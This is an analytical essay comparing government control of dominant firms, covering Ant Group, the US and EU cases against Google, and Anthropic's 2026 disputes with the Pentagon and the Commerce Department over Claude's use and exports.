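The government began to signal a softer approach in 2023. *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023) reported the fine as a sign that the crackdown was ending. In August 2024 the market regulator declared that Alibaba had completed three years of supervised correction, according to KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*. President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February 2025. That May a Private Economy Promotion Law took effect, promising private firms equal treatment and protection from arbitrary fines. Companies can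 cite the law against officials, but the courts that would apply it still answer to the Party.

Ant has recovered part of its position. The Business Times' *Jack Ma-backed Ant Group set for high-stakes overhaul of billion-user Alipay* (2026) reports that Alipay has a billion users. Ant's overseas business, Ant International, which became a separate company in 2024, raised $1.2 billion in July 2026, according to Liu's *Fintech firm Ant International raises US$1.2b to fuel global growth* (2026).

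Enforcement was rising again by mid-2026. *'Not a crackdown'* (Chen, 2026) describes agencies summoning executives, opening investigations and naming offenders, with at least four announcements on a single day in June. Zhu Tian, an economist in Shanghai, told Chen that this was not a return to 2021 but that companies' fears were understandable. In July the government published a draft amendment that would extend the e-commerce law beyond online marketplaces to services such as payments and delivery, according to *China Moves to Govern the Platform Economy It Built* (2026). The draft is open for public comment, as were the November 2020 lending rules that helped to stop Ant's listing the day after they came out.

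## Google, American courts and the European Digital Markets Act

The U.S. Justice Department and eleven states sued Google for monopolising internet search in October 2020, the month of Jack Ma's speech in Shanghai. The case is still in the courts more than six years later. The European Union has meanwhile passed the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties for the largest platforms in advance.

Google had never received a charter or licence, so the American government had no grant to withdraw. Instead, it had to prove that Google had broken the Sherman Act, the antitrust law it had once used against Standard Oil. Having a monopoly is legal in itself, so the case depended on how Google had kept one.

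### Paying to be the default

Phones and browsers come with a default search engine, and many people never change it. Google paid the companies that control this default a share of the advertising revenue from the resulting searches. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes such contracts with browser developers, including Apple and Mozilla. Google made similar deals with phone makers and mobile networks. Cult of Mac's *Apple's lucrative Google search deal is safe* puts the payments at $26 billion in 2021 and the sum at stake for Apple at about $20 billion.

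Apple had considered switching to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In an analysis that the American think tank AEI quotes, Apple estimated that it would receive about $40 billion from Google over five years and $20 billion from Microsoft, even assuming that Microsoft would at first hand over all of Bing's revenue from Apple's users. Press reports put Google's payment at 36 per cent of revenue. At that rate Google would have collected about $111 billion and kept $71 billion after paying Apple.

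Google earned more partly because it had more users. A search engine improves by recording which results people click, and a larger audience attracts more advertisers. Google handled 89.2 per cent of American searches and 94.9 per cent of those on mobile devices, while Bing had 5.5 and 1.3 per cent, according to iClarified's *Judge Rules Google Illegally Monopolized Search Market* (2024). Google's payments to be the default search engine kept most of the traffic away from rivals, which helped Google keep earning enough to afford the payments.

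In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google "is a monopolist, and it has acted as one". He found that Google's contracts for default search placement closed off a substantial part of the market and made it harder for rivals to compete, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024).

### The search remedy

The government wanted Google to sell its web browser, Chrome, and possibly its Android phone system later. In September 2025 Mehta refused, writing that the plaintiffs had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restraints (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also declined to ban payments for default placement because he thought a ban would help Google and could harm Apple and consumers.

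The Department of Justice lists what he ordered instead. The judgment lasts six years.

| Order | What it could change |
|---|---|
| No exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini AI app | Phone and browser makers can carry rival products too |
| No payment that depends on keeping a Google product in place for more than a year | Rivals can bid for the default every year |
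| Certain competitors get some of Google's search index and data on how people use its results | Rivals can improve without having Google's traffic |
| Google must supply search results and text advertisements to certain competitors | A newcomer can offer a full service while it builds its own |

Apple's figures suggest that a yearly auction will change little by itself, because Google can outbid Microsoft every year. The data and the supplied results matter more, since they could help a rival earn more from each search, but that will take time, and Google can keep paying for the default in the meantime. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedy therefore fails to address the conduct at the centre of the case.

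### How AI changed the case

Mehta gave much weight to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes an answer instead of listing links. No witness at the 2023 trial described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. In passages that Tech Policy Press quotes, he wrote that AI tools "may yet prove to be game changers", although no AI company had yet taken market share from Google.

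The chance that new technology would weaken Google's monopoly anyway gave the judge a reason not to force a sale, though he admitted that predicting the future was not "exactly a judge's forte". Google could also have used default deals to win the market for AI assistants, so he extended the limits on its contracts to cover its Gemini app.

*A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) argues that leaders in digital markets often lose their position suddenly. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable until the iPhone arrived, and Apple executives have attributed a drop in searches on its Safari browser to AI tools. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the opposite of what Mehta expected has happened since the ruling. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, rose 45 per cent in the year after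 the ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

Google's share price is weak evidence about its search business alone, because investors are also betting on its AI products. AI could take searches away from Google's existing service while Google wins the AI market. In that case, Mehta's limits on Gemini contracts would matter more than his decision about Chrome.

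### The appeals

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court in Washington to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision letting Google keep sharing revenue with Apple and others. The states warned that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

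In October Google asked the court to throw out the finding that it had a search monopoly, arguing that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The dispute is over whether bidding to be the default search engine counts as such competition. Offering Apple the most money is a form of competition, but few other companies could bid. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

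Google and the Justice Department also disagree about how to carry out the remedy. Google says the department is demanding measures beyond what Judge Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The 1996 telephone law led to similar arguments.

### The advertising case

The Justice Department and several states sued Google again in January 2023, over the technology that places ads on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news page, the site's ad server offers the ad space for sale, an exchange runs an auction in a fraction of a second, and advertisers bid through buying tools. Google owns a major product at each stage: the DFP ad server, the AdX exchange and the AdWords buying tool.

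In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its ad exchange, AdX, to DFP, its ad server for publishers. Montoya adds that Google's auction rules favoured its own business and let it overcharge publishers. The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell both products.

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale, which she called "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). In Montoya's account, she thought a sale would be too complex and that rules on conduct could do the same job. She also criticised the government for not having a buyer. Possible buyers had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. AI was a factor here too, because she thought it might threaten the growth of advertising on websites.

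The order lets Google keep all its businesses but requires it to make its ad exchange, AdX, and its ad server for publishers, DFP, work with competing products. AdWords may not steer bids towards AdX unless that serves the advertiser's goals. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance. The order lasts six years, not the fifteen the government requested, and gives almost no protection to customers who fear retaliation.

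The Department of Justice (2026) called the outcome a significant victory and said that Google's executives kept offering new concessions during the remedies trial. Thames Water's lenders also improved their offer when they faced a worse outcome. The government probably won more from Google by threatening a sale than it could have by asking only for rules on conduct.

The department said in September that it was still considering its options. Google is appealing, and publishers who have sued it separately in New York want their trial to go ahead without waiting (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

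### Duties set in advance

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had already brought antitrust cases against Google. It ruled in 2017 that Google had favoured its own shopping service in search results, and Google's last appeal failed only in 2024. The EU's courts annulled a 2019 Commission decision against Google.

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 takes a different approach. As de Streel (2026) explains in *EU Big Tech Laws*, its authors thought antitrust cases were too slow, did little about economies of scale and network effects, and left officials without good means of checking compliance. The Act covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, app stores, browsers and social networks. A company that provides one is presumably a gatekeeper, and so has to follow the Act's rules, if it meets three tests:

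- It has yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and it operates in at least three member states.
- The service has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and more than 10,000 business users a year.
- It has passed those user thresholds in each of the last three years.

Chief Justice Waite's test in *Munn* had no such numerical thresholds. The Commission can depart from the thresholds. It did not designate Bing, because Microsoft showed that the service was too little used to be an essential gateway, and it designated the iPad's operating system, which fell below the threshold, because its users were locked in. De Streel counts seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) with 23 services between them.

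The 22 duties have applied since March 2024, and de Streel sorts them into four groups.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stop gatekeepers from using one service to favour another | They may not rank their own products above rivals' or tie two of the listed services together |
| Help users to switch | Users can remove built-in apps, change defaults, install apps from outside the official store and take their data with them |
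| Open the platform to other businesses | Rival app stores and devices can connect to Apple and Android phones, and rival search engines can get data on clicks and queries |
| Make online advertising clearer | Gatekeepers must explain advertising to the businesses that buy and sell it, and need consent to combine a user's personal data across services |

The rule on clicks and queries resembles the data-sharing order that Mehta made in September 2025, nearly five years after the American government sued. The European rule took effect eighteen months before his order, without anyone first having to prove that Google had broken the law.

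### Fines and open inquiries

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its store. It also fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription. Meta had by then added a free option that used less personal data, and the Commission began examining whether that option complied with the Act.

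Apple's fine equaled about ten days of its payments from Google, so the fine alone would not persuade Apple to change a profitable practice. As a last resort, the Act allows a breakup of a gatekeeper that violates it at least three times in eight years. De Streel says the rules have changed Apple and Android phones significantly, for example by adding screens where users choose a browser. But the availability of better choices does not show that many people have switched.

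The Act's list of services includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but not AI models. When de Streel wrote, the Commission had not designated Amazon, Microsoft or Google as a gatekeeper in cloud computing, because none met the threshold for business users. In November 2025 it opened inquiries into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft for their cloud services anyway, aiming to finish in about a year. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features to rival AI services and share search data, aiming to finish in six months.

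### A new kind of utility law?

De Streel argues that the Digital Markets Act and its companion, the Digital Services Act, are an emerging form of public-utility regulation, although neither law mentions utilities. Older regulation accepted monopolies and controlled their prices. Since the late 1970s, regulators have more often tried to give rivals access to the part of an industry they cannot copy, as the United States did with local telephone lines in 1996. He places the Digital Markets Act in this newer tradition.

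He looks for four elements of utility regulation in the two European laws: access, protection from risk, universal service and control of market structure. The Digital Markets Act is strongest on access, with duties of equal treatment that resemble a common carrier's. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users and society every year. Together with privacy law, the two acts may also oblige platforms to offer a free version without personal profiling, which would be an early form of universal service. Neither act requires companies to separate their businesses except as a last resort.

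Christopher Yoo and Giovanna Massarotto object that big platforms are not natural monopolies, and that regulators who assume a monopoly is inevitable may help make it permanent. The Bell System's history supports this warning, since its regulators approved nearly every merger. But the Digital Markets Act is meant to help competitors enter, so the objection applies less to it than to a licence or a price cap.

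In other work, Yoo finds that access duties work best where products are standardised, connections are simple and technology is stable. De Streel accepts that digital platforms are more complicated and keep changing, which makes it hard to decide what to open and how.

The comparison with utilities also leaves out what utilities received in return for being regulated. Samuel Insull asked for regulation because it came with an exclusive territory. Gatekeepers got nothing comparable in return for their new duties, which helps explain why Apple has fought those duties so hard.

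### Breakup or restraint

Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, accepts that Google first won the search market with a better product, but objects that the two judges who later found it had broken the law left it with the means to do so again. Montoya points to evidence that Google introduced new tactics each time it dropped an unpopular policy, and that it violated remedies in other countries. The Justice Department warned that Google could manipulate its advertising algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect".

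Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, defends Mehta's refusal to break up Google, on the principle that a remedy should fit the wrong. Google says that Brinkema had no reason to undo its acquisitions because she found they had not harmed competition (Mulholland, 2025). It also says that its advertising exchange handles 55 million requests a second and has to keep working.

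The case for a restrained remedy is stronger in search. The illegal conduct was a set of contracts, and selling Chrome would not have stopped Google from paying Apple. A ban on payments would have addressed the conduct more directly, though Apple might have kept Google as the default without being paid.

The case for a breakup is stronger in advertising, where Google runs the auction and also supplies tools to the buyers and sellers. The 1984 telephone breakup removed a similar conflict of interest. Google's conflict will remain, and the monitor overseeing the company will have to check an enormous number of automated auctions for bias.

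Brinkema's worry about finding a buyer was reasonable for a quick sale, but the Standard Oil and Bell breakups needed no buyer because existing shareholders received shares in the new companies. AdX might still be hard to separate from the rest of Google's systems.

American judges are unlikely to order many breakups under current law. They have refused all three that federal agencies sought against large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Amazon and Apple still face monopoly trials.

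## Frontier AI developers and governments in 2026

Like Google, frontier AI developers grew without a charter. No government gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind an exclusive territory or a renewal date. Their obligations come from contracts, export rules, a few new laws and their own promises. In 2026 the American government clashed twice with Anthropic over who decides how people may use its Claude models.

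### What developers receive and owe

Governments are customers of frontier AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and it made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, so the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement was about one day's revenue.

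Developers depend on officials more for chips, electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets, according to The Cairo Review. They also benefit from light regulation, since an American company needs no federal licence to train or sell an AI model, and no public body sets its prices.

| Where | Main duties in law |
|---|---|
| United States, federal | No licence or compulsory test. Export controls apply, as do the terms of any government contract |
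| California | Since January 2026 the largest developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state |
| European Union | Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Since 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms |

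The European duties apply to American companies because they cover any such model on sale in the EU. Chinese officials also steer developers through state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize its AI companies, and that doing so could drive away the researchers who make them useful.

Developers have made promises that go further than American law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model becomes highly capable at hacking, biology or improving AI. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new Mythos model from general release and gave it to selected organisations to find flaws in critical software. Companies can rewrite these promises whenever they like. But the promises weaken the case against public control, because a company that calls its own model too dangerous for general release can't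 easily argue that the government should treat it like any other product.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill with little or no human control. Judge Rita Lin explains in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while the limits were in place.

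In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

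Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private production for national defence. Presidents have used it for steel in the Korean War and medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

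The two threats contradicted each other, since the label is for companies considered dangerous and the Defense Production Act is for companies considered essential. It was also unclear whether the government could use the Act to make Anthropic retrain a model, because ordering researchers to build a new version of Claude is more complicated than ordering a factory to produce more steel.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to switch. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company.

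The ban on military contractors using Claude threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its own Pentagon work. Under Hegseth's order, an aircraft maker that sold fighters to the military and used Claude to write software for its passenger jets would have had to give up either Claude or its military contracts. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the order. The company feared losing 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

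### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Challenges under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its other claims in Judge Lin's court in San Francisco.

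| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The label under an older procurement law, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The label under the 2018 Act |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks all three | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the label |
| Judgment | 27 August: Lin finds for Anthropic on most claims and makes the block permanent | 25 September: the court upholds the label by two votes to one |
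| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In April the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war.

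In the August judgment, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The older procurement law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press.

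The government's conduct supported her. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use it.

The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down during military operations. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, so the two courts disagree about the motive as well as the law. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing,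 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the Washington majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

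Technical facts settle part of this disagreement. A model stays fixed after delivery, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, which answers the fear of sabotage during a battle. The company could still have trained Claude beforehand to refuse certain orders. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

Both Anthropic and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and that remaining doubt is a good reason for it to do so, but not for stopping an aircraft maker from using Claude on passenger jets. The Washington ruling does not revive that wider ban, because it covers only the Pentagon's own systems and the contractors' work on them.

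The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's order protects Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors unless a higher court overturns it. According to Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a sign of division within the administration. The request for a rehearing was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

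### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is a public version of the more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model.

The order relied on export controls administered by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order therefore covered foreigners living in America and Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as users abroad. The company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone late that night, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

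The order reportedly came after Amazon told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, Amazon's warning made the White House worry about Chinese access. The Cairo Review doubts that this was the main reason. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, rents computing power to it and develops competing models, so it had commercial reasons both to report the jailbreak and to stay quiet.

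The Commerce Department issued the order, but who made the decision is less clear. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, AI developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising together without a settled rule on who could stop a release.

On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

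Export controls worked faster than the supply-chain label. Litigation over the label took months, and a judge blocked most of its effects within a month. The export order removed two products from the world market in one evening. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts such orders from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, so a company can challenge them mostly on constitutional grounds.

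The order was also clumsy, because it was meant to keep foreigners from using the models but left American customers without them too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a future order would harm fewer Americans, and officials might be more willing to issue one.

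Foreign customers have learned that the US government can cut off access to an American model without notice. The Cairo Review predicts that this will make open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because users can download and run them on their own computers.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

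### The June executive order

In June 2026 President Trump also issued an executive order on testing AI models before release. The administration had withdrawn an earlier version in late May and changed it slightly. The Cairo Review describes the main terms:

- Developers of the most advanced models can give the federal government access during a 30-day period before release.
- Officials test the models against classified benchmarks and keep the company's information confidential.
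- Taking part is voluntary, and a developer does not need a licence or official approval to release a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The department then published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, but soon took it down.

Advocates of stricter safety rules think the arrangement is too weak without compulsory tests. Opponents of regulation fear that early government access will become a form of approval. Their fear has some basis, because several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects to see new models early and discuss major launches.

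If government testers find that a new model can help people attack power grids, the executive order gives officials no power to stop its release, but the Commerce Department could still restrict exports, as it did with Fable 5. The order is therefore less voluntary in practice than on paper. Developers also have a reason to cooperate, since a problem found before launch is cheaper to fix than one that leads to a shutdown afterwards.

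### Economic leverage

Economic leverage is the ability to harm the other side by withholding something it needs, and Anthropic had little of it in February. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly, with the government's personnel office blocking it at once and the Treasury removing it by the end of the following week.

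The military needed more time, so Trump and Hegseth allowed it up to six months for the change and demanded that Anthropic keep supplying the Pentagon in the meantime. With Mythos, Anthropic then had something the government badly wanted. By early June, the press had reported that the NSA was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

Unlike a railway, which can stop its trains, an AI developer cannot switch off a model it has installed on the military's own computers. It can only refuse to supply the next one. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former technical employee of an AI company, estimates that a seized model would fall behind the best commercial models within about three months. Withholding the next model is therefore a serious threat, but only if competitors do not sell an equally good one. The threat would be decisive if one developer were far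 ahead in a capability the military could not wait for, or if every leading developer refused the same contract term.

Developers depend in turn on the firms that supply their computing power. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 raised about $81 billion, the most on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is more than ten times what the listing raised and about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic's revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, so investors expect it to cover the commitments much sooner, but the plan leaves little room for a long ban on its best models.

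Suppliers have influence too. A cloud company that hosts a model can see signs of misuse and report them to the government, as Amazon's warning in June showed. According to the Cairo Review, such companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Officials could also put pressure on a developer through its suppliers, for example by moving a rival ahead of it in the queue for chips or electricity. That pressure would become decisive if it lasted longer than the developer could delay its next model.

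Such pressure could also destroy what the government wants. In jhallard's imagined scenario, officials force a developer to remove safeguards from its model. A few essential researchers resign, investors become nervous, and the company struggles to pay for its computing contracts. The government guarantees the company's debts and gains control, but by then competitors have overtaken the company.

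Anthropic's experience does not support the part of this scenario about investors. Investors bought into its listing, the largest share sale on record, less than nine months after Hegseth announced the label. But Lin's order had blocked most of the government's measures since March, so the listing does not show how investors would have reacted to the full ban.

### Political leverage

Political leverage is the ability to change what officials want to do, or what courts and legislators will let them do. Anthropic gained more from this kind of leverage than from any threat to withhold Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and civil liberties groups. The briefs did not persuade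 the Washington majority, but they make it harder for the government to present the dispute as one company's complaint.

AI companies and their investors also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. Because the two groups want different laws, their spending partly offsets each other's. It would have more influence if the companies agreed on what they wanted from Congress, as the railways did when they asked for an end to rebates.

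The government's political position is weakest where its powers are unclear. Officials stretched a procurement law to cover a domestic critic and an export law to cover a chatbot, and Judge Lin ruled against them on the procurement law. A statute that specified who may block a model, what evidence they need and how the decision can be appealed would be much harder to challenge. Members of the administration and Congress have also raised the possibility of public stakes or nationalisation.

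Anthropic's pending request for a rehearing in the D.C. Circuit could change the balance of power between AI developers and the government before Congress does. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad intent. If the ruling stands, other developers that sell to the Pentagon will have a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms before a dispute becomes public.

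## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Pentagon moved against Anthropic about two years after American defence agencies began using Claude. Governments usually waited longer to act against older firms, except where the original grant included controls. The table counts from a year when each firm was clearly dominant. Standard Oil has its own row because it grew without the land and legal powers that railways received.

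| Case, and starting year | What the state granted | Years to first binding constraint | Years to structural change or takeover | The state's fallback | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1765 (gains Bengal's taxes) | Monopoly of English trade with Asia, and power to make war | 8 (Regulating Act, 1773) | 48 (loses India monopoly, 1813), 93 (Crown takeover, 1858) | Weak, because Britain needed the Company to hold India | Shares fell 6.4% against the Bank of England's before the 1813 Act |
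| American railways, about 1870 | Public land, and power to buy land for track | 17 (Interstate Commerce Act, 1887) | 47 (wartime takeover, 1917) | Public operation, at a loss of over $1 billion | Railway shares rose when the 1887 Act passed |
| Standard Oil, 1880 | No monopoly | 26 (pipeline clause, 1906) | 31 (breakup, 1911) | Independent oil companies | 15% more oil-related patents after the breakup |
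| Electric utilities, 1907 | Exclusive territories | 0 (price control came with them) | 28 (Holding Company Act, 1935) | City purchase, and federal power from 1933 | Registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18 |
| Bell System, 1921 | Permission to merge with rivals | 13 (Communications Act, 1934) | 63 (breakup, 1984) | Weak after the unpopular Post Office year, stronger once MCI arrived | 19% more patents in Bell's fields than in similar ones |
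| English water, 1989 | Regional monopolies, with 25 years' notice | 0 (price cap came with them) | None after 37 | Special administration, never used on a water company | Debt rose from almost nothing to over £60 billion |
| Ant Group, 2011 | A payment licence and light rules | 9 (listing halted, 2020) | 10 (restructuring plan, 2021) | Strong, with state banks and WeChat Pay | Value fell from a planned $310 billion to $79 billion |
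| Google in the United States, 2020 (lawsuit) | Nothing | 5 (search order, 2025) | None, after two judges refused to order sales | Weak, with Bing at 5.5% of searches | Alphabet shares rose 45% in the year after the search order |

The totals depend a good deal on the starting dates. Google was dominant before the government sued it, so its five-year total is a minimum. Counting Bell from 1894, when it owned 95 per cent of American telephones, would increase its total from 63 years to 90.

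The delay before price control is zero for electric utilities and water companies because a state that grants a monopoly can regulate its prices from the same day. Early control didn't prevent later trouble. Electric utility holding companies grew beyond the reach of state commissions, and Thames Water piled up debt under Ofwat's supervision.

### Offers to be regulated

Companies have often asked for regulation or made concessions when they feared something worse. Insull wanted state commissions to replace city politicians who could license a rival. AT&T wrote its 1913 letter while the postmaster general was helping to draft a nationalisation bill. Thames Water's lenders and Google improved their offers under similar pressure.

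The timing suggests that the threats produced the offers, but it doesn't show that the offers were good. Insull's offer came with an exclusive territory, and AT&T's promise to share its long-distance lines covered few calls.

Standard Oil fought its breakup to the Supreme Court, and the utility holding companies fought the 1935 Act for years. Neither could have bargained for much, since the government wanted to dissolve them. Apple has resisted the Digital Markets Act, which gave it nothing comparable to the territory Insull received. A firm is likely to volunteer for regulation only if it believes the threat and expects the deal to leave it better off.

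### Weak first laws and sudden crises

Lawmakers tend to discover a law's gaps after companies and courts have used them, and then have to wait for another chance to legislate. Parliament set up supervision of the East India Company in 1773 and took 11 years to replace it with Pitt's stronger version. Congress took 19 years after creating the Interstate Commerce Commission to give it clear power to set railway rates. Oil pipelines became common carriers in 1906, but it was 1922 before the commission cut the very large minimum shipment that kept small producers out.

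By contrast, the 1935 Holding Company Act was severe from the start and lost force later. Governments also do not always repair a weak law. After a decade of lawsuits over the 1996 rules on leasing telephone lines, the Federal Communications Commission abandoned the main rule.

A crisis can give governments a chance to legislate. Marcuzzi and Terzi find that governments tended to step in against chartered trading companies only when the harm from inaction had become politically hard to ignore. The Dutch East India Company was effectively bankrupt by the time the state nationalised it in 1795. The Holding Company Act of 1935, which followed Insull's collapse in 1932, fits the same pattern.

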